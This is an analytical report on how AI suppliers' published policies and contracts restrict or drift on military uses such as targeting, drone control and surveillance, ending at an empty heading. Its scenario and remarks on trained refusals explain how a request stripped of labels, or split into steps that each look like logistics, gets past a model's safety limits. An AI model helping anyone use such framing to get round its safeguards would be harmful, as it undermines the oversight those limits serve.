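# How limits on military use weaken when general-purpose AI enters defense procurement, and which ones hold

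## What a limit on military use is and how it weakens

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks and was not built for one military function. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell these models to businesses and the public and publish rules on their use. Some of these rules restrict military work, especially on weapons and surveillance. Armed forces now buy the same models. A limit on military use is a rule, contract term, technical barrier or law that keeps them from using a model for a particular purpose. Much of the argument over these limits has involved the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.

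### Why the buyer settles the use after the purchase

Earlier military AI was built for a specific purpose. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to spot threats in drone video that analysts had been watching for sixteen hours a day. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called this "a single, urgent tactical challenge" in *Written Statement for the Record*. Software that labels vehicles in a video feed cannot write a memo, so a commander who wanted a memo-writing tool had to order one separately.

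Developers train large language models on web pages, books and computer code, and users assign the models tasks in ordinary language. A staff memo, the transcript of an intercepted phone call and a table of buildings with coordinates all reach a model as text. A model that can summarize meeting minutes can therefore also summarize intercepted calls, and one that can rank suppliers by risk can also rank buildings by military value. Users can switch between these tasks without buying anything new or needing an engineer.

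Language models already do several of these jobs inside the Maven Smart System, the targeting and command platform that grew out of Project Maven. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, they work on uploaded documents, find patterns across thousands of objects detected by vision software, help analysts develop courses of action, and help with the paperwork for sharing intelligence with allies. A recommendation algorithm in the same platform ranks the forces available for a strike. CSIS does not attribute that ranking to the language models, though a user with a list of detections and a chat window could ask the model for a ranking.

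Users also build things the seller never saw. During the 2026 war with Iran, technical specialists working beside operators at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, prototyped dozens of apps (Vincent 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). Nobody drafting a contract a year earlier could have listed them. Stanley has described the same practice with Maven's algorithms: "our operational community then takes the process and they reconstruct it" (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

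### Who buys, who sells, and how much

The key office on the buying side is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which Stanley heads. It became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, after President Trump ordered the rebranding (Vincent 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). The office runs both the Maven Smart System and the portal that ordinary staff use to reach commercial chatbots.

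Model companies sell to the Pentagon directly, as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI did under agreements CDAO (2025) announced in July 2025. They also reach it through integrators, contractors that build another company's model into a system they sell to the military. Palantir is the integrator for the Maven Smart System, and its software ran Anthropic's model, Claude, to provide the platform's language features. The company that wrote the limits may then have no direct dealings with the people using its model.

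The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, at first with only Google's Gemini. Since August 31, 2026, it has also offered OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok, which xAI developed and Starshield AI supplies (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Claude was due to be added until Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract limits. All three models on the portal are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. A defense official told Nextgov (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026) that the portal offers several models so people can pick whichever they prefer for a certain task.

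Officials counted about 80,000 people in the department using generative AI before the portal. In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Other official figures are hard to reconcile with these. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had claimed 1.5 million daily users (DefenseScoop, 2026). A day after Mazol's figures appeared, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) quoted a higher total from another senior official.

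The counts of agents, programs in which a model carries out a multi-step task for its user, are even less precise. Officials spoke of 100,000 in April 2026 and "hundreds of thousands" on May 1, and Stanley put the number at "over 60,000" in testimony two weeks later. They may have been counting different things. An outsider cannot tell from these numbers how many separate uses exist or what they are. In July, Senator Warren's office (2026) published a letter to the Pentagon about the failure to tell Congress and the public "how these tools are used at all".

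The uses that OpenAI and the Department of War have announced for ChatGPT Mil are mostly office work. The department described it as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summaries of guidance, contract drafting and compliance checklists, then ends with "a wide variety of research, planning, mission support, and administrative workflows". Mission support can cover nearly anything a military does. The portal also keeps absorbing narrower tools. In June the department began moving data from GAMECHANGER, a search engine for defense policy documents, into it. The department did not wait for clear rules before launching the portal. "The rules were unclear, so we just blew through that," Michael said of the period before it opened.

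### Four places where a limit can sit

A supplier can put a limit in its published policy. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) defines an acceptable-use policy as a developer's policy on how customers can or cannot use a foundation model, which is another term for a general-purpose model. These policies usually prohibit both types of content and whole domains of activity. They bind customers only because the developer writes them into its terms of service or license, and the same study found that use policies across digital technologies are enforced unevenly. A public document may also not apply to military customers. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave, but, as *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out, the company has acknowledged that the document does not govern military deployments.

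A limit can also be written into a contract, and that version is often the one that counts, because a government customer can negotiate terms that differ from the public ones. When eight companies agreed in May 2026 to put their products on the Pentagon's classified networks, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* gave the purpose as "lawful operational use". Readers cannot learn from the companies' public policies what that phrase permits.

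Limits can also be built into the technical system. Developers filter some material out of the training data and use human ratings to train the model to avoid answers that would break their policy. A supplier may also run filters and monitoring around the model, which together with the trained refusals make up its safety stack. A refusal takes effect when the request is made, without anyone having to consult a contract. But the model has only the text it is given. If a user strips the labels from a table of depots, nothing in the numbers shows whether the depots belong to friend or enemy.

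The Pentagon, as the buyer, also controls part of the technical system. GenAI.mil handles no classified data, so an analyst is not allowed to load secret intercepts into it, even if the supplier's policy would permit it. The Pentagon can lift that restriction. Mazol said in September that frontier models would spread to the secret and top-secret networks and to special access programs, the most tightly held category.

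*Mind the Gap* (2024) gives a more pessimistic view of technical limits. It argues that controls meant to stop the spread of AI for surveillance and target-finding are infeasible, because developers train commercial models on large amounts of personal data and cannot or will not remove it. This argument concerns the spread of these abilities, but a supplier that still runs a model can refuse a particular customer's request even if the model has them.

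The fourth place a limit can sit is in law, which includes statutes, the law of war, and the military's own directives. Directives bind military personnel but are less permanent than statutes. Law applies whether or not the supplier cares about the use. But it permits a great deal, since choosing and striking military targets in an armed conflict is normally lawful, and the buyer's own lawyers are the first to interpret it.

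### Restriction drift and scope growth

Suppose a company sells a model to a military transport command for logistics planning. Its policy and the contract both say that customers may not use the model to select or rank targets. For months planners paste in lists of their own depots, with stock levels, road distances and delivery dates, and ask which to resupply first. The model estimates how much a delay at each depot would hurt operations and sorts the list by that estimate.

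After war breaks out, a planner who needs to protect convoys asks the model which roads the enemy depends on for fuel. A week later, a colleague pastes in a list of the enemy's depots and asks which matter most to its front-line units. The model uses the same method it has applied all year to friendly depots, and each request still looks like logistics. An officer from the strike staff then asks for a copy of the answer, which gives the command a list of targets ranked by the model.

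In scope growth, a contract spreads to uses, users or sums that nobody specified at signing. The contract's limit stays the same, but the use goes past it, in this case through steps that the people involved might honestly not notice.

Restriction drift is a change in the limit itself. The company could weaken its one sentence in several ways:

- It deletes the sentence, perhaps in a general tidying of the policy.
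- It narrows the sentence, so that customers may not use the model to select targets "without human review". Ranking is now allowed, and so is selection if an officer signs off. The company can get the same result without an edit by deciding that "select" never covered a list from which a person chooses.
- It adds an exception for approved government customers. The public still reads a ban, and the transport command is exempt from it.
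- It replaces the sentence with permission for any use the law allows. Since the law allows armies to rank targets, the limit on this use is gone.
- It leaves the wording alone, learns of the target list, and does nothing.

The last item, non-enforcement, turns growth into drift. Until the company knows about the list, the use has gone beyond the rule without changing it. Once the company knows and lets the use continue, the rule has changed in practice, and the next officer can reasonably treat the practice as the rule. Someone looking for drift can compare two versions of a policy or contract, but growth leaves the text unchanged and shows up only in records of use, which the buyer holds and may classify.

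The example is invented, but the Pentagon already runs targeting and logistics side by side. Stanley told Congress that his office had connected logistics and personnel datasets for the Iran campaign while its Maven teams added new sources of signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Maven has partly grown in the opposite direction to the example, from targets to supplies. It began with drone video and, by Stanley's account, helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He has since said the job is "no longer just the tactical use cases" and must include supply chains back to procurement. The platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). It grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. With that many functions on one screen, "logistics planning"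 describes what a user is doing at a given moment rather than which product the military bought.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats supplier limits themselves as a hazard. A vendor can change what a state's armed forces are able to do through its policies, its updates or its withdrawal of service. The paper calls this risk "supplier boundary control" and proposes an architecture in which the military can replace any model. The worry is reasonable, since a force that plans a campaign around a model has a real problem if the supplier changes its mind halfway through. It also implies that some supplier limits work, because a limit threatens the buyer's control only if it can restrict what the buyer does.

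### What an assessor has to find out

The practical test of a limit is whether, and when, it would stop a buyer who wanted the forbidden use tomorrow. In the transport command's case, a trained refusal would stop the officer before the list existed, provided the model recognized the request for what it was. A commander or military lawyer who knew the rule and objected might also stop the officer then. Monitoring could detect the use only afterward, and only if the supplier could see the command's traffic and had someone reading it. The supplier could bring a contract claim only after learning of the breach, and a lawsuit can take months from there. The published policy would not stop the use if the contract does not incorporate it.

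Timing matters because military uses can be short. Stanley told Congress that his teams' systems had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds". A supplier that needs a week to notice the list and a month to suspend the account would act long after the strikes.

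## Reading a supplier's policy across its versions

An assessor can start with a supplier's published policy. It may not bind a military customer at all, but it is usually the only one of the supplier's limits that outsiders can read in full, and old versions remain available. The assessor collects dated versions, marks what changed between them, classifies each change, and checks which of a fixed set of military uses each version would allow.

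### Comparing the texts

Anthropic keeps its superseded policies online with their effective dates, and OpenAI publishes a changelog that goes back to February 2021. When a company doesn't keep old copies, someone else often has them. Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry* relies on a comparison between Google's live page and a copy archived in February 2024. The software company Databricks hosts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025). The appendix of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) preserves policy lines that OpenAI has since deleted.

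A policy can take effect weeks after a company posts it. OpenAI posted its current policy on October 21, 2026, and it took effect on November 20. Anthropic's took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas, a site that automatically archives companies' terms. The site had captured the text three weeks earlier.

Companies' summaries of their policy edits can leave out important changes, so they can't replace a comparison of the versions. OpenAI's changelog describes the January 10, 2024 update as "clearer", with "more service-specific guidance", but that update also deleted the company's ban on military use. Anthropic's announcement of its August 2025 policy revision likewise did not mention that the rules on weapons had become stricter. *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* showed this by comparing the two versions.

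An edit to a supplier's policy can delete a limit, narrow it, add exceptions to it, tighten it or only reword it. Rewording is hard to tell from narrowing by eye, so it helps to check each version against the same sample uses. If the answer to whether a use is allowed changes for any of them, the company has changed the rule, whatever it called the edit. Otherwise, it has probably only reworded the policy.

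The four sample uses here are:

- translating intercepted phone calls between foreign soldiers
- ranking a list of targets for a strike staff
- steering an armed drone
- profiling residents of the buyer's own country from data bought from brokers, such as phone locations and purchases

The imagined customer is a US defense agency acting within the law. "Barred" means the wording prohibits the use on an ordinary reading, and "open" means no clause applies to it. "By approval" means the public text bars the use but the supplier reserves the right to permit it. A general ban on violence or harm counts as "unclear", because a government will argue that it does not cover lawful force.

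### Google

Google joined Project Maven in 2017 and supplied software that picked out objects in drone footage. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and that its purposes were non-offensive. In spring 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, which ran into 2019. AP noted that the company confirmed this only days before it published a set of AI principles. Other contractors carried on the work, and Maven grew into the targeting platform it is now.

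Google called the principles "concrete standards" and listed four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. These were technology likely to cause overall harm, weapons and other technology mainly meant to injure people or directly help injure them, surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms", and technology whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights. In the same post, Google promised more work with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

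Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, traced Google's principles to the months of internal debate over Maven. Yet the principles do not clearly forbid Maven, because software that labels vehicles in a video is not a weapon, and Google could have argued that its main purpose was to save analysts' time.

Google soon had to apply the principles to a much larger contract, the Pentagon's Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), which would pay one company up to $10 billion over ten years for cloud computing. Google withdrew from the bidding in October 2018. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that parts of the contract fell outside its government certifications. It added that it would have bid for parts of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers.

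The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and in December 2022 awarded its successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Google's exclusions on weapons and surveillance had not changed since 2018. Joining JWCC was a smaller reversal than it appears, because the four companies compete for separate orders and each can pass over those it does not want. But the public cannot check which orders Google has passed over, if any. Cloud customers also decide what to run on the machines they rent, so a promise about what Google would "design or deploy" covers only part of how those machines are used.

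Google removed the list of excluded applications in February 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the pledges on weapons and surveillance were gone. *Responsible AI*, Google's post announcing the new principles, gave several reasons. AI had become a general-purpose technology as common as mobile phones, and governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. Google also cited global competition for leadership in AI, and said democracies should lead and like-minded companies should support national security.

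Google still promises to proceed only where benefits substantially outweigh risks, and to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". *Google revises AI principles, lifting ban on weapons and surveillance applications* goes a little too far in treating the whole list as deleted, including the promise about benefits and risks. But nothing replaces the bans on weapons and surveillance in either Google's post or *Our AI Principles*, the page that sets out the full text. Google also considers whether a job needs custom research or only general-purpose technology. It considered something similar in 2018, but the weapons ban then applied however ordinary the tool. A standard chatbot sold to a targeting staff would now presumably pass more easily than a custom-built system.

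These principles are promises about Google's own conduct, while its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) sets the rules for customers. That policy was last modified in December 2024 and was still in use in August 2026. It has no clause on military use and does not mention weapons. Users may not facilitate violence, or track or monitor people without their consent, but Google may make exceptions where "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public".

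These texts were in place when Google signed a classified-network agreement with the Pentagon in 2026. Turner, a researcher who fought the deal from inside, writes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, insisted that the company's principles "haven't changed". Hassabis's claim fits the published text since February 2025, but not since 2018.

### OpenAI

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm," including "weapons development" and "military and warfare." The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported that OpenAI had dropped the words "military and warfare" when it rewrote the page. The new version still banned using the service to harm oneself or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, confirmed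 that the military could not use the service to develop or use weapons, injure people, destroy property or breach the security of computer systems, but declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use.

Felix first said that the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer, with universal rules that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". In a later email, Felix said that OpenAI wanted to pursue certain national security projects, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the update was meant to provide "the ability to have these discussions". Felix in effect conceded that the rule had changed, since only clarifying the old ban would not have allowed work that it had ruled out.

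The edit still has a fair defense, because the old ban, read literally, would have stopped an army hospital from scheduling appointments with ChatGPT, which harms nobody. The ban may also have had little force, since The Intercept had reported in 2023 that OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce it against the Pentagon. But Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI and warfare, said the new wording let OpenAI support military operations as long as the product did not directly involve weapons development, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, saw a shift from safety to legality, which matters because much weapons development and warfare is lawful.

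Later versions are more detailed and in some places stricter. By October 2025 the weapons clause covered "development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons". If that clause applied inside the Pentagon, a contracting officer who used ChatGPT to draft a missile order would break it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* pointed out a gap in the surveillance wording, since OpenAI's ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals" might not rule out monitoring that the law allows.

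OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, keep the weapons clause and forbid national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval". They also forbid customers to automate high-stakes actions in those fields without human review. In a June statement hosted by Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) had described this rule as covering "decisions". The new text also covers transactions, submissions and any other step that materially affects a person's rights or safety, so the written rule is now stricter.

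The same document lets OpenAI grant "case-by-case exceptions" to its bans, each limited to the approved partner, use and conditions. National security customers must also comply with limits in a separate set of principles, which OpenAI published in July 2026 with *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). The company wrote the principles after listening sessions with staff and advice from David Kris, a national security expert.

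OpenAI refuses in its principles to support mass domestic surveillance, the evasion of legal oversight, and high-stakes decisions, including those on the use of force, made without "appropriate human judgment". The scope of these refusals depends on two definitions.

The definition of human judgment requires people to make informed decisions about the type of target, the length and area of the deployment, and the constraints on the system, but not to approve every action. A drone that chose its own targets within those limits might therefore meet the definition. OpenAI states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", though systems that automate much of the process need closer review. It has also said that its contract with the Pentagon rules out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons, a stricter limit than the principles set.

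The definition of mass domestic surveillance covers "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring". An agency that buys location data under a written procedure will argue that its analysis is authorized and constrained. The definition also covers inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. An agency that flagged residents by inferred religion and denied them a permit would breach that part even if it had bought the data legally.

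OpenAI expects its approvals to build up into a kind of case law. It has promised to share the precedents with its staff, within legal and security limits, but has not promised to publish them.

### Meta, Anthropic and xAI

Meta releases its Llama models for anyone to download, under a license that includes an acceptable-use policy. In 2024 the policy prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. That November, days after reports that Chinese military researchers had used the model, Meta announced that US defense and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Meta left the ban in the public text, so a reader who checked only the license would have wrongly concluded that the Pentagon could not use Llama. One project Meta described was Scale AI's adaptation of Llama for planning operations and identifying adversaries'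 vulnerabilities, which is close to ranking targets.

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) made no provision for government customers. It barred the design or use of weapons and the tracking of people's communications without their consent, and it listed "battlefield management applications" as a forbidden kind of surveillance. In June 2024 the *Usage Policy* (2024) added a paragraph that lets the company adjust the restrictions in contracts with "certain governmental customers" to fit the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate.

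Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* described the first use of this power. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as spotting sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic said its other restrictions remained, including those on the "design or use of weapons". The 2023 policy had forbidden customers to "utilize" weapons, but the June 2024 policy omitted that verb from its list, which ran "produce, modify, design, market, or distribute". Anthropic evidently still read the rule as covering use, though a customer's lawyer could have disagreed.

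The current text closes that gap. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not develop or run software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement", or fit weapons to drones. The ban on tracking people now extends to "analysis of previously collected data", which covers profiles built from bought records. These changes affect ordinary customers. For example, a start-up that arms drones cannot build its guidance software on Claude under the standard terms.

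Anthropic's rules on policing moved the other way. In 2024 it banned every official law enforcement use except a short list of permitted ones. The current text instead lists what police may not do, such as letting Claude make or suggest a decision to arrest. *Usage policy update*, Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, presented the rewording as a fix for exceptions that had made the rule hard to follow. A police use on neither list was forbidden in 2024 and is now allowed, unless it impairs people's rights.

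The paragraph on government contracts has not changed since 2024, but the exceptions Anthropic is willing to make have grown far beyond foreign intelligence. In February 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it supported all lawful national security uses except mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Ranking targets for a human commander is neither of these, yet Anthropic's current public policy, in force since November 12, still forbids targeting by anyone without a special contract.

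xAI never published a ban on military use that it could loosen. The acceptable-use policy that it adopted in January 2025 told users to obey the law and not to harm people, and the weapons it named were weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological ones. Six months later xAI signed its agreement with the Pentagon.

### The grid

The grid shows the answers for the imagined defense agency. In the row for Google's current principles, a job marked "open" is open only after Google has weighed its benefits and risks.

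| Version | Translating intercepts | Ranking targets | Steering an armed drone | Profiling residents from bought data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, principles, June 2018 | Unclear | Probably barred | Barred | Unclear |
| Google, principles since February 2025 | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| Google, user policy, December 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By approval |
| OpenAI, before January 10, 2024 | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
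| OpenAI, from January 10, 2024 | Open | Unclear | Barred | Unclear |
| OpenAI, from November 20, 2026 | By approval | By approval | By approval | Unclear even with approval |
| Meta, Llama policy with the November 2024 exception | Open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Barred | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | By approval | Barred | Barred on Anthropic's reading | Barred |
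| Anthropic, position toward the Pentagon, February 2026 | Open | Open | Open unless fully autonomous | Barred if it amounts to mass surveillance |
| Anthropic, from November 12, 2026 | By approval | By approval | By approval | By approval |
| xAI, January 2025 | Open | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Some of these answers are judgment calls. A strict reader would mark translation as barred under Google's user policy, reasoning that it helps someone monitor people without their consent. OpenAI's old ban could also be read more narrowly than it is in the grid, because "military and warfare" appeared under the heading of physical harm, and translation harms nobody directly.

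### Why the wording changed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their limits between January 2024 and February 2025. The timing suggests a common cause, and government demand fits the dates well. OpenAI named a project with DARPA. Anthropic announced its exceptions in the same post as Claude's arrival on Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies, and Meta announced its exception with a list of contractors. Google named no customer but signed with the Pentagon five months later. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, used records obtained through a lawsuit to document close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

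Competition among the suppliers is harder to separate from demand, since a company that fears losing a customer to a rival is responding to both. OpenAI and Anthropic each tightened a published policy, which is evidence against competition weakening the published texts. But a supplier that can approve exceptions loses few government sales by publishing a strict ban, so competition would loosen the approvals instead. Anthropic's approvals did widen, from foreign intelligence analysis in 2024 to all lawful uses except two in 2026.

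Google and OpenAI both argue that democracies should not fall behind authoritarian states. A company acting for this reason could have made an exception for democratic governments and kept the ban for everyone else. Meta and Anthropic did roughly that by opening their models to chosen agencies. OpenAI now ranks possible partners partly by their democratic governance. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance for all customers, which is a broader change than this argument supports.

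Staff pressure helped to end Google's part in Maven in 2018 and to produce the principles. Researchers at the time opposed some kinds of military work much more strongly than others. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 58% of machine-learning researchers strongly opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools and 6% for military logistics. Fewer than 1% of those who opposed work on the weapons said they would do nothing about it.

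Google staff have continued to object to its military work. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported a director's departure over the Pentagon contracts in June. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) covered the resignation of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, in October. Days later, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) cited a BBC report that other staff had left or were preparing to leave. Google has nevertheless kept its agreement. The 2018 staff protest targeted a single small contract, which Google could drop at little cost, whereas general-purpose models now bring in far more government business.

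Companies may also have changed their minds, and there is evidence for this. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) reports interviews in which nearly everyone raised ethics but nobody called military use a "deal breaker" for their firm. The interviewees distinguished tools with both civilian and military uses from tools made for combat, and several thought human control could make the more harmful uses acceptable. OpenAI's 2026 principles follow much the same reasoning, and the company describes them as "an evolution in our approach". Google said in 2018 that it would adapt its approach as it learned. A blanket ban on military work was a crude rule that a company could replace in good faith.

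Even if a supplier edits its policy in good faith, however, the answers the old version gave are still lost. Which version applies to a customer that signed before the edit depends on the contract. A contract that refers to the supplier's policy "as updated" takes in every later change, whether looser or stricter, while one that copies out the policy keeps the wording from the day it was signed.

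## Finding the contract that governs a given use

A published policy binds the military only through a contract. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026) calls the US approach "regulation by contract". The rules for military AI increasingly come from separate agreements between the government and each vendor, which bind only the parties that signed them.

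One model can therefore reach the government under several sets of terms. By late 2025 Anthropic had a prototype agreement with the Pentagon, a Pentagon version of its usage policy that contractors had accepted, and an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other agencies. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. These facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. An assessor has to work out which arrangement covers a user before asking whether "Anthropic's policy" forbids a use.

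### Whose terms come first on each route

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman sorts federal AI purchases by purchasing route, because the route determines whose terms the two sides start from. Most routes fall under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts.

The most common type of contract falls under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which covers goods and services already on the commercial market. The supplier's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy, are the starting point. The regulation limits what the government can demand beyond normal market practice, so an agency that wants wider rights has to ask for them and often pay. Under the FAR's *Commercial computer software* (2026), agencies buy software on the licenses the public customarily gets,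 if those licenses comply with federal law. The defense rules have no standard clause on the military's rights in commercial software, so the license agreement has to set them out, under the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Contract clause* (1991).

The Pentagon can use this route for most AI developers. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026), in force since February 1, lets contracting officers treat anything sold by a "nontraditional" defense contractor as commercial, meaning a company that has not recently held defense contracts under the government's full cost-accounting rules. Once the Pentagon has bought a product as commercial, officers generally have to keep buying it that way unless the head of the buying organization decides otherwise. This helps suppliers keep their limits on use, because commercial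 purchases start from the supplier's own license. In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered officers to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, but on this route they can do so only if the supplier agrees.

Agencies also get AI, such as Microsoft Copilot, as a feature added to software they already license. The existing agreement governs the AI, though the parties may have signed it before the feature existed. An agency that wants different terms for the AI has to renegotiate the whole agreement, so the supplier's default terms usually remain.

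GSA negotiates master agreements, known as schedules, from which other agencies place orders. An agency that orders this way inherits GSA's terms and has little authority to change them, so it generally cannot override a supplier's acceptable-use policy if the master agreement includes one. By the same logic, if GSA negotiates a limit out of the agreement, no agency that orders under it has that limit. GSA can also end a central deal for everyone. When it terminated Anthropic's "OneGov" contract in early 2026, all three branches of government lost access to Claude through it, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

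FAR Part 15 gives an agency the most room under the FAR to negotiate its own terms on use, data and transparency, but it is slow, and agencies tend to avoid it for AI.

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI were other transaction agreements (OTs), which the FAR does not govern. Certain statutes still apply, but the supplier's license and the FAR's clauses apply only if the parties write them in. In its guide to OTs, the Department of Defense (2023) lets officials invite companies to propose their own terms and expects the terms to change as a project matures. Any production award that follows the prototype needs to be read separately.

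The guide also advises officials to consider whether the government should have the right to change an OT on its own, and whether the supplier would then be compensated. An assessor should look for such a clause, because if it covers the terms on use, the Pentagon could remove a supplier's limit without the supplier's consent.

| Route | Whose terms are the default | Who can change them | How a supplier can contest a use |
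|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The supplier's | Agency and supplier together | Contract Disputes Act claim |
| AI added to an existing license | Those of the existing agreement | The parties to that agreement, usually by reopening it | Contract Disputes Act claim |
| Order under a GSA schedule | Those GSA negotiated | Mainly GSA and the supplier | Contract Disputes Act claim |
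| Negotiated purchase (FAR Part 15) | The agency's draft, with FAR clauses | Agency and supplier together | Contract Disputes Act claim |
| OT | Nobody's | Both parties, or one alone if the agreement allows it | Whatever process the agreement provides |

### When documents in the same contract conflict

A commercial contract usually combines a list of what the government is buying, standard federal clauses, and often the supplier's license as an attachment. An order-of-precedence clause ranks these parts, and the higher-ranked one governs if two conflict. In the standard clause for commercial purchases, the list of products and services ranks first, followed by the paragraphs on matters such as disputes and payment, then a clause that applies various statutes, and then the "addenda", which include software licenses.

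Suppose a supplier's license forbids customers to rank targets, but the list at the top of the contract describes the product as "decision support for all lawful missions". A government lawyer would argue that the two conflict and that the description takes precedence. If the phrase appeared instead in a document ranked below the addenda, the license, as an addendum, would take precedence. If the contracting officer never attached the license, it may not be part of the contract at all. BSA, a software industry group, told federal rule-writers in July 2026 that some contracting officers are reluctant to attach commercial terms.

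BSA was objecting to a planned rewrite of the clause, part of a wider overhaul of the FAR for which the government published several proposed rules in June (Hogan Lovells, *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules*, 2026). The rewrite would delete the specific mention of software licenses and rank other clauses incorporated into the contract above the addenda. BSA was concerned about intellectual property, but a supplier's limits on use are often in the same license. An "any lawful use" clause among the incorporated clauses could then override those limits.

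Federal rules also override some license terms. An agency generally cannot promise to cover a supplier's legal losses without limit, because it cannot commit money that Congress has not appropriated. In a 2018 rule, the General Services Administration (GSA) gave its clause on unenforceable supplier terms priority over the supplier's agreement. The clause targets terms such as automatic renewals and material changes that a supplier makes on its own after the sale. A supplier that tightens its online policy may therefore be unable to hold an existing GSA customer to the new version, even if its license refers to the policy "as updated".

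A limit on use is less exposed to being overridden, because procurement law does not generally entitle an agency to use commercial software for every legal purpose. In 2021 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) complained that the FAR's ranking of contract terms was unclear and could let supplier terms displace those of the federal contract, especially where federal law bears on a subject only indirectly. The EPA also noted that many commercial licenses let the supplier cut off a customer that breaks the rules, which conflicts with the dispute process required in federal contracts. A supplier can therefore keep its ban on targeting but lose the ability to cut off the agency, which is its fastest way to enforce the ban.

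### Making a claim against the government

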